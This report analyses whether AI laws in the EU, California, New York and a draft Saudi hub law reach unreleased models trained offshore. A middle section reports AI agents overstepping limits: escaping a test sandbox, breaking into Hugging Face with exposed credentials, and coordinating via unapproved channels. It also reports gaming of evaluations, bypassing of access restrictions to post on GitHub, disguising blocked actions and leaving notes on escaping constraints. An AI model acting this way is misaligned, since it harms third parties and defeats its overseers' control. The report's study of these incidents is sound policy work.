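# Unreleased and internally used AI models trained offshore: which laws apply before market entry

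## How AI laws decide when a model is regulated, and what an offshore zone changes

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training. A developer runs a learning procedure over an enormous body of data, on thousands of specialised chips, and keeps the resulting numbers, called the model's weights. Since 2024 legislators in the European Union, California and New York have placed duties on developers, such as assessing whether a model could cause a catastrophe and reporting serious incidents. Each duty has a trigger, the event or fact that makes it begin to apply.

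Safety rules for ordinary products usually apply once a manufacturer supplies them. A kettle, for example, must meet the rules when it goes on the market, but not while it is a prototype in the workshop. Much AI law follows the same pattern. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace this to assumptions that lawmakers took from product regulation: that developers build first and then deploy, that danger comes from use by outsiders, and that duties should therefore begin at market entry.

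AI companies use their most capable models in-house before release, sometimes for months. Some governments with land and electricity to offer, including Saudi Arabia, have proposed hosting data centres where another country's law would apply. A model that a company trains in such a data centre and keeps to itself may still be covered by AI law. The California and New York statutes expressly mention internal use, and some duties depend on the amount of computation or on the company itself, so they begin before release. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls the EU AI Act's coverage of internally used models an open question, with serious arguments on either side.

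### From plan to retirement

Before training a large model, the developer decides on its size, its data and its training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Two kinds of legal duty can apply at this planning stage. A compute-based duty may begin when a company plans to exceed a set number of operations. A developer-based duty applies to a company because of what it is or does, so it may already apply when planning starts. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, includes a developer-based duty. According to Kwon and Casper, large developers must file a disclosure statement with a state office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.

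During pre-training, a model learns general patterns from text and other data, typically by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. This stage usually takes weeks or months and uses most of the compute. If a statute sets a compute threshold, a training run that crosses it does so at a specific time, whether or not anyone outside the developer knows.

The developer then post-trains the model, using shorter rounds of training to teach it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. The refusals are mostly for outsiders' benefit. Kwon and Casper note that companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research.

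Internal use starts when a company's staff begin using a model, which may be before training ends. Pistillo cites examples from the companies' own documents. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. Anthropic deployed several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 to its own staff during late-stage training, and a growing number of them used it. Staff can use a model for anything from legal drafting to designing the next model. A company can also keep a model internal permanently. A few rules are triggered by internal use, including provisions in California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act on models that a company uses "extensively" in-house.

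Most rules were written for the release stage, with products in mind. A market-entry trigger applies when the developer first supplies the model, or a system built on it, on a given market. Some laws instead apply when a service is offered to the public, even without a sale. The EU AI Act has a further trigger, "putting into service", which includes supply for the provider's own use in the Union. Much of the European dispute is about what that phrase covers.

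When a model is retired, the developer stops running it. None of these triggers starts at retirement, but the weights remain as files unless somebody deletes them, and the company can copy them or run the model again years later.

These stages can be hard to separate in practice. A model in daily use inside a company may keep learning from the company's data while it gains access to more tools. Kwon and Casper argue that it can go from an experiment to something the staff rely on without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. "Extensive" internal use is therefore a less precise trigger for regulation than a release, which has a date, or a compute threshold, which has a number. Kwon and Casper find that neither California nor New York has defined the term.

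### Which models, which persons, from what moment

A rule for AI models must specify which models it covers, who owes the duty, and when the duty begins. These are separate questions, so a company or model can still be within the law's scope before a duty begins.

In the United States, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), would impose obligations that begin at different moments. It would cover everyone who develops advanced AI systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce"; Kwon and Casper use a system trained with 10^26 operations as their example. A covered developer would have to hand over code, training data and model weights whenever the Department of Energy requested them, even if it had deployed nothing. A separate prohibition on deploying without complying would apply only once the system was released or made accessible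 "outside the custody of the developer". On Kwon and Casper's reading, a company that automates its own research with such a system would arguably have to hand over these materials, but it could never breach the prohibition, which is the part of the bill that carries enforcement.

California's SB 53 splits its duties in a similar way. A developer must publish a transparency report only once it makes the model available to a third party, but it must assess catastrophic risk from internal use even before then. A company can therefore be subject to a statute, own a model of the kind the statute covers, and not owe a particular duty yet, so it helps to check each duty separately for an unreleased model.

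Location also matters under the RAISE Act, which covers only frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Whether a training run in the Gulf meets that description depends on where the engineers work and what "in part" means. Other statutes leave their geographic reach to general principles of jurisdiction.

### Territory, nationality and effects

International law recognises several grounds on which a state may regulate conduct. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) applies them to data centres, following the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a standard digest of the subject. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens in its territory. The principle also covers conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there, though lawyers often treat effects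 as a separate ground. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own nationals, including companies, wherever they act.

If a California company with customers in Germany trains a model on chips in Saudi Arabia, Saudi Arabia has a claim to jurisdiction because the training takes place on its territory, and the United States has one because the company is American. The EU may also have a claim under the effects principle if something the training run produces has effects in Europe. These claims do not cancel each other, so the developer may have to obey several governments at once. The EU AI Act has a rule that resembles the effects principle, in a scope provision concerning AI systems whose output is used in the Union.

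Effects are the weakest basis for regulating an unreleased model. A model in storage has had no consequences abroad yet, so a government relying on effects would have to argue that the risk of a future accident or theft of the weights counts as one. Nationality is a stronger basis because it applies from the first day of planning, wherever the chips are.

A government may have the power to make a rule but not to enforce it. Lawyers call the first power jurisdiction to prescribe and the second jurisdiction to enforce. A parliament can write a rule for conduct abroad, but its inspectors may not enter a data centre there without the host government's consent. The regulating government has to rely on what it can reach at home, such as a subsidiary, a bank account, a director or access to the market. Richardson and colleagues write that a claim of jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily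 give a government control over it. Whether it can compel access or restrict the use of the chips depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements.

The company that operates the data centre also has a nationality, which may differ from the developer's. Richardson and colleagues compiled 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States and tried to identify the operator of each. US companies ran 18% of the projects by number and 48% by investment value, which the researchers use as a stand-in for computing capacity. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the US share of value was 56%. Chinese companies ran 8% of all projects and 5% of the value. Saudi Arabia was one of only five countries in the data with both US and Chinese operators. These figures are rough, because they come from public sources, data collection ended in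 the third quarter of 2024, and the team could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects. Still, they suggest that a company with no American ties may be training its models in a data centre run by an American company.

### Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law

Here, an offshore zone means a data centre, or part of one, that is located in one state but governed wholly or partly by another state's law. Diplomats and lawyers call this a data embassy. *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies* (Meenagh, Koroleva and Imam, 2025) dates the idea to 2017, when Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to keep critical government data there. Monaco made a similar agreement in 2021. Each arrangement needed its own treaty because the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which protects ordinary embassies, did not clearly extend to a stand-alone data centre. Bahrain has had a data-embassy law since 2018,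 according to Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope*, and the United Arab Emirates has made agreements with France and Italy.

Saudi Arabia's proposal is wider, since it would open the arrangement to private companies. The Communications, Space and Technology Commission, the Saudi regulator, took comments on a draft Global AI Hub Law from 14 April to 14 May 2025, as CST (2025) announced. A "hub" in the draft is a data centre in the kingdom, or a physically isolated and clearly marked-off section of one. There are three types. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) and CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) agree on how the draft divides the roles:

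| | Private Hub | Extended Hub | Virtual Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The guest country, a foreign state | A company, the "operator" | A service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia, with official approval |
| Whose data and services it holds | The guest country's, for its sole use | The operator's own, or its subscribers' | Its customers' |
| Whose law governs | The guest country's | The guest country's | That of a "designated foreign state", where the customer is domiciled or incorporated |
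| Treaty with Saudi Arabia | Necessary | Necessary, along with agreements that bring in the operator | Not always necessary |

The draft gives the Private Hub the most generous terms, judging by the passages quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. The guest country would enjoy "appropriate immunities and privileges for the staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack", within limits set by the treaty. In a Virtual Hub, the designated state's courts and public authorities would have "exclusive jurisdiction" over the customer's content, and CMS expects Saudi authorities to help enforce those courts' orders. For the Extended Hub, the guest government would have to guarantee that the operator obeys the relevant laws and follows international best practice in data protection and cybersecurity.

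Commentators disagree about which law governs the Extended Hub, the type that matters most for a private AI developer. Clyde & Co, CMS and Meenagh and colleagues all say the guest country's law governs it. EnterpriseAM's *Sovereign AI data centers to land in the Kingdom*, a business-news summary, says the operator manages the hub in compliance with Saudi law while the guest country applies its own framework to the hosted data. The difference may stem from a provision, reported in Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), that keeps the operator subject to Saudi law outside the Extended Hub unless it has a specific exemption. Most likely, then, guest law applies to the services inside the demarcated area, Saudi law applies to the company's affairs outside it, and the treaty sets the boundary between the two.

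Saudi Arabia would also keep some authority over these sites. According to Al Tamimi & Company, local authorities could intervene in a Private Hub in an emergency, and the same provisions would apply to Extended Hubs unless the parties agree otherwise. Pinsent Masons report that in Virtual Hubs the kingdom could act against hosting that it reasonably considers harmful to itself or to another state. The Council of Ministers could end any arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the guest country ceased. In a Virtual Hub, the protections would then continue for a transitional period of, for example, 120 days. For the other two types, Al Tamimi & Company refer to the period set in the treaty. Computer Weekly therefore overstated the draft when it reported that operators would "answer only to the laws of their home nations" and that the law would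 forbid the Saudi state from intruding.

None of this is law yet. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026), which covers a similar scheme by an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, described the Saudi draft as not yet enacted in January 2026. CMS's country guide, *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, still listed it as unenacted in May. In July, DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026) reviewed the "flurry" of AI policies and consultations that Saudi agencies had issued since March, and did not name the hub law among them. No enactment had been reported by early October 2026. The draft is best read as a proposed design for an offshore zone, the most detailed that any large state has published, which the Saudi government may still change or drop.

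Despite its title, the Saudi draft does not regulate AI systems or the governance of models, according to the CMS country guide. The guide also says that Saudi Arabia has no AI-specific statute, only non-binding guidance alongside general rules on data and cybersecurity. The draft allocates jurisdiction over "data, applications, infrastructure and services". A training run would presumably count as something the operator does with hosted infrastructure, though nobody has tested this.

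For a developer, the zone changes only the territorial link. The host state agrees that the guest country's law will apply inside the zone instead of its own. That agreement does not bind other governments. A Californian company in a Saudi hub is still an American company, and a product it later sells in Paris is still on the EU market.

A statute imported into an offshore hub keeps its own conditions for when a duty begins. Nils Rauer, an AI lawyer in Frankfurt quoted by Pinsent Masons, welcomes the draft because a hub could let the EU's data rules and the AI Act apply in Saudi Arabia "without any complex implementation procedure". Perhaps it could, but if a duty begins when a company places a model on the Union market, training that model in Riyadh under German law does not trigger it, because Riyadh is not in the Union and the company has supplied nothing. To change that, the treaty would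 have to adapt the statute's wording as well as declare that it applies.

### Four cases and two developers

Four hypothetical cases help separate the triggers. In each, a developer trains a model in an offshore zone using just over 10^26 operations, the threshold for California's frontier model rules, and no one outside the company ever uses the model. The cases differ in what the company does with it.

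- **Case A.** The company stores the model and never uses it.
- **Case B.** Staff inside the zone use the model, solely to build its successor.
- **Case C.** Staff in an office in the EU use the model, which itself stays on the servers in the zone.
- **Case D.** The company keeps the model private, trains a smaller model on its outputs and sells the smaller one in the EU.

Case A gives a regulator the least to act on, because the company has only trained a model and stored it. Only duties based on compute or on the developer could apply. In Case B, the company also uses the model in a way that Pistillo singles out as potentially concerning, but all of that use happens inside the zone, so it involves neither supply nor foreign territory. In Case C, the weights stay where they are, but people in the EU send requests and read the answers, which makes the EU's territorial claim much easier to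 state. Case D is an example of distillation. European buyers get a product that owes its abilities to a model they cannot see, and it is uncertain whether selling the product creates any duty regarding that model.

A company training its own model would most naturally use an Extended Hub, whose operator may host for itself as well as for subscribers, as Clyde & Co note. A Private Hub is for a foreign government's sole use. In a Virtual Hub, the governing law follows the customer's domicile, so a Saudi developer could not use one to obtain foreign law for itself. The cases do not specify which guest country has signed the treaty, because the answer may change with the country.

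Each case has two versions with different developers. One is a large Californian company with enough revenue to count as a "large frontier developer" under SB 53 and with staff, assets and customers in many countries. The other is a host-state company with no sales abroad, except in Case D, where the smaller model is its only foreign product. In Case C, this company has an office in the EU but sells nothing there. American authorities can claim jurisdiction over the Californian company based on its nationality and have many ways to enforce that claim. They have no such basis for a claim over the host-state company, and outside Cases C and D the EU would struggle to identify any link to it.

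No offshore run of this kind is publicly known. None can have happened in the Saudi hubs, because the law that would create them is not in force, and the Estonian and Monegasque sites in Luxembourg began as stores for government data. Still, Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026) reported in September that Saudi Arabia plans more than 14 gigawatts of computing capacity, and that the American developer xAI and the Saudi company Humain are building large-scale AI infrastructure there together. The article mentions no frontier training run, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, because a company that meant to keep its model private would have little reason to announce one.

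## What unreleased models can do, and the case for and against regulating them

The offshore question matters mainly because companies tend to use their newest models internally before releasing them. In 2026, unreleased OpenAI models twice affected people outside the company in ways it had not intended. It is still open whether legal duties should begin before release, since there are decent reasons for waiting.

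### How long companies keep a model to themselves

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. The public record is less complete for newer models. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write that internal use before release usually lasts weeks or months. They cite Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced capabilities relevant to cyberattacks, which was available inside the company at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. Pistillo adds two models but doesn't say how long they were used internally. Anthropic wrote that it had used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 "substantially internally before deploying it", and OpenAI mentioned internal use of a pre-final version of GPT-5.5 in that model's documentation.

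Sometimes a company announces what a model has achieved long before anyone else can use it. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. Two months later, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), only a limited group inside the company had access to the model.

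Any average of such lead times covers only models that were eventually released, but an offshore run of the kind in Cases A to D would produce a model that never is. Anthropic seems to have at least one candidate, the unreleased "Model 2" covered in its risk report of August 2026. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. The newer Mythos model scored below the older one, so scores do not rise steadily from one generation to the next, and Model 2's eight-point lead cannot be converted into months. It is also unclear why Anthropic has not released Model 2, though thezvi suggests that it may be specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release.

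### What staff can do that customers cannot

Customers normally reach a model through an interface that limits what they can do and meters and logs their use. The developer has also trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added filters. Kwon and Casper write that staff inside the company may be able to rewrite a model's standing instructions and connect it to other tools. The model may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code, run programs on company servers and start training runs. Some internal set-ups let one AI system choose which other systems to use, with little human supervision.

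The same weights can therefore be much riskier inside a company than outside it. An employee with the right permissions could use an internal system to cause harm, either deliberately or through careless instructions. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* also raises the worry that outsiders could obtain an internal model, given the state of AI companies' security.

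The most consequential internal use is building the next model. Transformer reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic said Claude wrote over 80% of its internal code, and OpenAI said the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. Both figures are self-reported, and neither measures how much of the research the models do, because code is only part of research and a hundredfold rise could have started from almost nothing. OpenAI aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

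METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined internal AI use at several developers in early 2026 and published a Frontier Risk Report in May. It found that AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) did significant engineering work at AI companies, according to its June progress report (METR, 2026).

Kwon and Casper argue that these choices concern the public even if every released product is safe, because internal use determines what the company releases next and how soon. Internal use could also pass a flaw on to later models. Transformer describes how a model that helps with research might alter results or steer its users away from inconvenient ones, either because it has a hidden aim or because it tries too hard to complete a task. No one has shown that this has happened. In the closest reported case, which Transformer attributes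 to Reuters, an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI described the episode in a technical report the following month. It was running the agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The test environment was designed to keep the agents off the internet, but OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face using login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online and weaknesses they found in its systems.

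Two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, but it was running with reduced safeguards. The other, which carried out most of the attack, was an internal-only research model of comparable size. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things. A small number of staff used it, and the company did not intend to release it. In a separate incident on 19 July, agents running a different internal-only model regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

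OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at its offices for six days. Two were from METR, and the third, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was working under contract to METR. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack, some after noting in their written reasoning that it fell outside their assigned tasks.

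OpenAI first said the models were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR came to think the agents were mainly trying to work out how the scoring software judged their answers. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as set. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

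METR's account is the best check on OpenAI's, but it is not fully independent. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They did not verify OpenAI's own report. METR took no payment, but it used OpenAI's models for free, and METR estimates that this used about $400,000 in credits.

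Hugging Face suffered the main harm. The agents ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on the company's site. According to Elastic, a security software company, Hugging Face later found that the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to cybersecurity tests, in five datasets.

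According to OpenAI (2026), the agents also entered four accounts on four other services during the incident, using two of them as a relay and a store. OpenAI had to rebuild part of its own research infrastructure, but says its customers' data was unaffected.

The reported damage was limited and mostly repairable. OpenAI's failure to notice in time is more worrying. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were misusing internal software, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. It then shut down the research model, locked away the weights and delayed some of its largest training runs.

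### The model that posted to GitHub

The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, it disclosed an earlier and much smaller incident involving the model that had disproved the Erdős conjecture. OpenAI had designed this model to work on its own for very long periods. During an internal evaluation, the model took on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the contest's rules required submissions on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then submitted its results on GitHub.

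OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already read it. Six successive record-setting entries cited the model's method. One of these was by Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic that another company was testing on the contest. Within weeks, other people working on training models were using an idea from a model that outsiders could not use.

The same model had also tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and disguised what it was doing after an automated check blocked it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring that covers whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. In a trial on earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the first several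 weeks after restoring access for some staff. OpenAI is the only source for these results, and the trial used a small set of cases.

The GitHub post was a mishap, whereas OpenAI chose to publish the Erdős result. In both cases, a model affected the outside world through its output while its weights stayed on the company's servers. The distilled model in Case D would be used for profit in the same way.

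### Should duties wait for release?

Both sides agree that a developer should owe some duties when it releases a model, but they disagree about whether it should owe any before then. The argument for waiting until release draws on the same product-safety tradition that produced market-entry triggers.

Most people are first exposed to a model when it is released, and anonymous users, some of them malicious, can then try to misuse it. But most internal testing harms nobody outside the company. Transformer compares it to employees driving souped-up trucks in a closed arena, where they may wreck the trucks or hurt themselves but don't endanger anyone on public roads.

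The victim of the Hugging Face break-in, however, was neither an employee of OpenAI nor a user of the research model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that it was like a plane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were never passengers. OpenAI claims in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, the agents were more dangerous inside the company than they would have been in a public product.

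Still, a dangerous model in the hands of the general public could do much more harm than one limited break-in. The exposure argument justifies heavier duties at release, but it does not justify having none earlier. OpenAI now accepts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. Toh (2026) concludes in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards should also cover risky uses "behind closed doors".

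Research is a better reason for restraint. A developer has to run a model to find out what it can do, sometimes with the safeguards off, and both of OpenAI's episodes began in evaluations. The company also says that limited internal use of its long-running model exposed failures that earlier tests had missed, so it could fix them before giving more people access. If the law treated the first internal use like a product launch, a company might have to complete its safety case before doing the work the case depends on. The EU AI Act makes some allowance for this with exemptions for research and pre-market testing.

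A rule can let research continue and still require a company to assess the risks, contain its experiments and report when something goes wrong. OpenAI has shown that such restrictions are workable. After the July incident it tightened controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity", in its own words, and continued its research. But its record also shows why some people would rather not leave the decision to the company. It paused one model after seeing it misbehave, but in the same few months it let a test continue after an alert about the agents taking it. It is impossible to say whether a legal duty would have changed the second decision, and a badly designed one could have produced only paperwork.

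Supporters of a release trigger can also argue that it is clearer because a release has a definite date, which internal use often lacks. OpenAI's descriptions of the research model show how unstable the categories are. On 21 July it called the model "pre-release", and a week later it said it had never intended to release the model. A law that depended on the developer's plans would have had to treat those two descriptions differently, although the model and the damage were the same.

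But the developer chooses the release date, and a company that never releases the model never reaches it. Other events can be dated just as precisely. OpenAI was able to say on which days it resumed its cyber tests, restored an internal service and stopped training the research model. A regulator could also require assessments at regular intervals instead of relying on a triggering event. For the risk that models act against their developers' intentions, METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than the current practice of assessing one model when it goes public. METR is trying this out, and *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round of assessments from August to October 2026. However, a great deal can happen between two assessments, given that the main attack on Hugging Face took three days.

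The remaining issue is jurisdiction. A state's authority is strongest in its own market, and a company that trains a model abroad and sells nothing never enters that market. Once an unreleased model has broken into a company's servers, as happened to Hugging Face, the state where those servers stand can point to damage on its own territory instead of arguing from future risk. That helps with punishment or compensation, but a duty to test or contain the model must apply before the damage occurs, and to impose one, a state needs a statute that covers internal use. Starting from the Hugging Face incident, Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU AI Act may be such a statute.

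None of these incidents is known to have involved an offshore zone. They happened in the research systems of an American company that chose to publish what it found, so they are weak evidence of how a more secretive developer would behave. They also aren't evidence that training abroad makes a break-in more likely. The agents got out through software weaknesses and lapses in supervision, which could occur in any country, so a data centre in Riyadh would not have protected Hugging Face any better.

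Of the four hypothetical cases, OpenAI's research model most resembles Case B, in which a company uses a model only for its own research. Case A, in which a company puts its finished model straight into storage, looks safer because stored weights do nothing, but the company could still cause an incident during training. Modern post-training often has a model practise tasks with real software tools. On 13 May, during one of OpenAI's training runs, an agent used a user's exposed credential to search Hugging Face for a missing file.

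## Whether internal use counts as market entry under the EU AI Act

Andrš warns that companies cannot assume the EU AI Act exempts what they keep in-house, though she writes only that unreleased models "may" fall under it. She considers the question especially important because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would create new versions of themselves without human help. The Act's text partly supports her claim. If a developer's staff in Paris use an internal AI system, the Act probably covers that system. The duties for the model inside it, which address large-scale risk, are much less certain to apply. When all the use happens in an offshore zone, most of the arguments for coverage fail because of the words "in the Union".

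### Systems and models have different triggers

The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. A model becomes part of a system once somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. For example, the weights of a language model are a model, while a coding assistant that staff use is a system that contains the model. The European Commission says in an FAQ on its AI Act help site that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as a system.

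Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers, wherever they are established, that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, or that place general-purpose AI models on the market. A company can therefore trigger the Act by using its own system, but using the model inside that system is not a separate trigger. The definition of a provider has the same gap. To be the provider of a general-purpose model, a company must develop it, or have it developed, and place it on the market.

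Article 3 defines the relevant terms. Placing on the market is the "first making available" of a system or model "on the Union market". Making available means supplying it commercially, with or without charge, for "distribution or use on the Union market". Putting into service applies only to systems. It means supplying one for its intended purpose, either directly to a deployer for first use or for the provider's "own use in the Union". A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority.

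Article 3(63) excludes from its definition of a general-purpose model any models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". It is unclear how this exception applies to a model that never reaches the market. On one reading, such a model is always "before" the market, so the exception lasts as long as the company uses it only for research and development. On another, the exception is a temporary allowance for products on their way to market, so a company with no plans to release a model cannot claim it. Recital 97 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles) limits the exception to models used for the "sole purpose" of such work, but the article itself doesn't include that limit.

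Whether a regulator can reach the model or only the system matters a great deal, because the Act places different obligations on each. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the Act bans certain uses of AI systems, places heavy requirements on systems used in sensitive areas such as employment and law enforcement, and sets transparency rules for chatbots and generated content. Other systems carry no obligations. An internal agent that writes training code would probably face transparency rules at most. The provider of a general-purpose model, by contrast, must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The models in Cases A to D all exceed 10^25 operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic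 risk.

An amended version of the Act dates from 27 July 2026. The Commission's summary of its proposed changes lists later dates for high-risk systems, lighter paperwork and more central supervision, but no change to Article 2's scope or to the definitions of market placement and putting into service. Pistillo revised his chapter in May and quotes the earlier text, so the exact wording is worth checking against the consolidated version.

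### Terms borrowed from product law

EU legislators took this vocabulary from product safety law, where "making available" has long meant supply. Pistillo therefore interprets the Act with help from the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. According to the guide, a product is put into service when its end user first uses it in the Union for its intended purpose. This concept extends product law to products that are never supplied to a customer, such as a machine that a manufacturer builds for its own factory, because the manufacturer's workers face the same dangers as a customer's workers would.

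This scheme suits general-purpose models less well. Supply is the natural trigger when one company supplies the model and another builds it into a product, as is often the case. It works less well as a trigger when the same company makes the model, builds the product and is the only user. Pistillo speculates that legislators may have seen no need for a "putting into service" trigger for models because Recital 97 already dealt with models that providers build into their own systems.

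### Four routes for internal systems

Pistillo identifies four ways the Act might cover internal systems. They depend on different links to the Union, which matters once the servers are abroad.

| Route | Provision | What must be in the Union |
|---|---|---|
| Own use | Article 2(1)(a), "putting into service" | The provider's use of its system |
| Wide market placement | Article 2(1)(a), "placing on the market" | The market on which the provider makes the system available for use |
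| Deployer | Article 2(1)(b) | The deployer's establishment or location |
| Output | Article 2(1)(c) | The use of what the system produces |

The own-use route follows the text most closely. The definition of an AI system applies whether or not its users work for the developer, and Article 3(11) expressly mentions own use. If "supply" means making something available, a company supplies an internal system for its own use when it gives staff in an EU office access. The "intended purpose" condition is not a major obstacle, because it depends on the use that the provider intends and describes in its documentation, which can be internal. Pistillo notes that it is still unclear how "in the Union" will be interpreted. For a cloud service, it could refer to where the employee sits or where the chips run. The first seems more natural, because an employee who types a request in Paris is using the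 system in Paris.

The argument from wide market placement needs more interpretation. Pistillo starts from the phrase "in the course of a commercial activity", which the Act leaves undefined. The *Blue Guide* associates commercial activity with providing goods in a business-related context. The EU's 2023 deforestation regulation also includes use in the trader's own business. If the AI Act's phrase is read the same way, a company could place a system on the market by making it available to its own staff for work. This argument would also apply directly to models, whether or not they are part of a system.

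Pistillo himself has doubts about this reading. In ordinary language, a company that keeps a tool to itself has not placed it on a market. The reading would also leave little difference between the two triggers, since most internal use in a company is business use. The drafters wrote "use in the Union" in one definition but "use on the Union market" in the other, which suggests they saw a difference. The deforestation regulation is weak support, because its drafters had to spell out that a trader's own use counts, and the AI Act's drafters wrote nothing similar for market placement.

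The deployer route is simpler. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, so a developer that uses its own system can be one. The Act covers deployers established or located in the Union, wherever the system was built. Pistillo's example is a foreign developer whose technical staff in the EU use a coding agent that the company built overseas.

The output route covers providers and deployers outside the EU when people in the EU use the system's output. Under Recital 12, outputs include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. In Pistillo's example, a foreign company uses an internal system that never leaves its servers abroad to automate AI research, then sends the results to its staff in the EU, who use them.

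However, Articles 2(1)(b) and (c) refer only to AI systems. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that the rules on general-purpose models regulate only the provider, while the rules on systems also cover deployers, importers and distributors. Using output in the Union therefore does not by itself trigger the duties that apply to models. To impose those duties on a company that sends research results from Riyadh to Paris, a regulator would still have to show that the company had placed the model on the Union market.

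### Recital 97 and the model inside the system

Recital 97 might supply that missing step. Under this recital, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and places that system on the market or puts it into service, the model should count as placed on the market too. The duties for models then apply alongside those for systems.

Pistillo finds this the most persuasive way to bring in internal models. He argues that companies mostly use general-purpose models internally, since those are their most capable ones, and that they build these models into systems by connecting them to tools, code and computing power so that they can do useful work. In his view, when staff in the Union start using such a system, the company puts it into service, and the model inside then counts as placed on the market. His example of internal use is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built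 around its Gemini models and used to improve its data centres, its chip design and the training of the models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

This leaves few useful internal models outside the Act. Weights that no one has built into a system would remain outside until release, but a company that wants its staff to do serious work with a model will nearly always build a system around it.

Pistillo also argues that the opposite reading would distort enforcement, because the Act would cover internal systems built on narrow and generally less worrying models but not those built on the most capable ones. This argument is weaker than it seems because a system can still fall under the system rules when its general-purpose model is outside the model rules, as Pistillo acknowledges in a footnote. The result would still be odd, since the system rules require so little of an internal research agent, but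 legislators may have accepted that.

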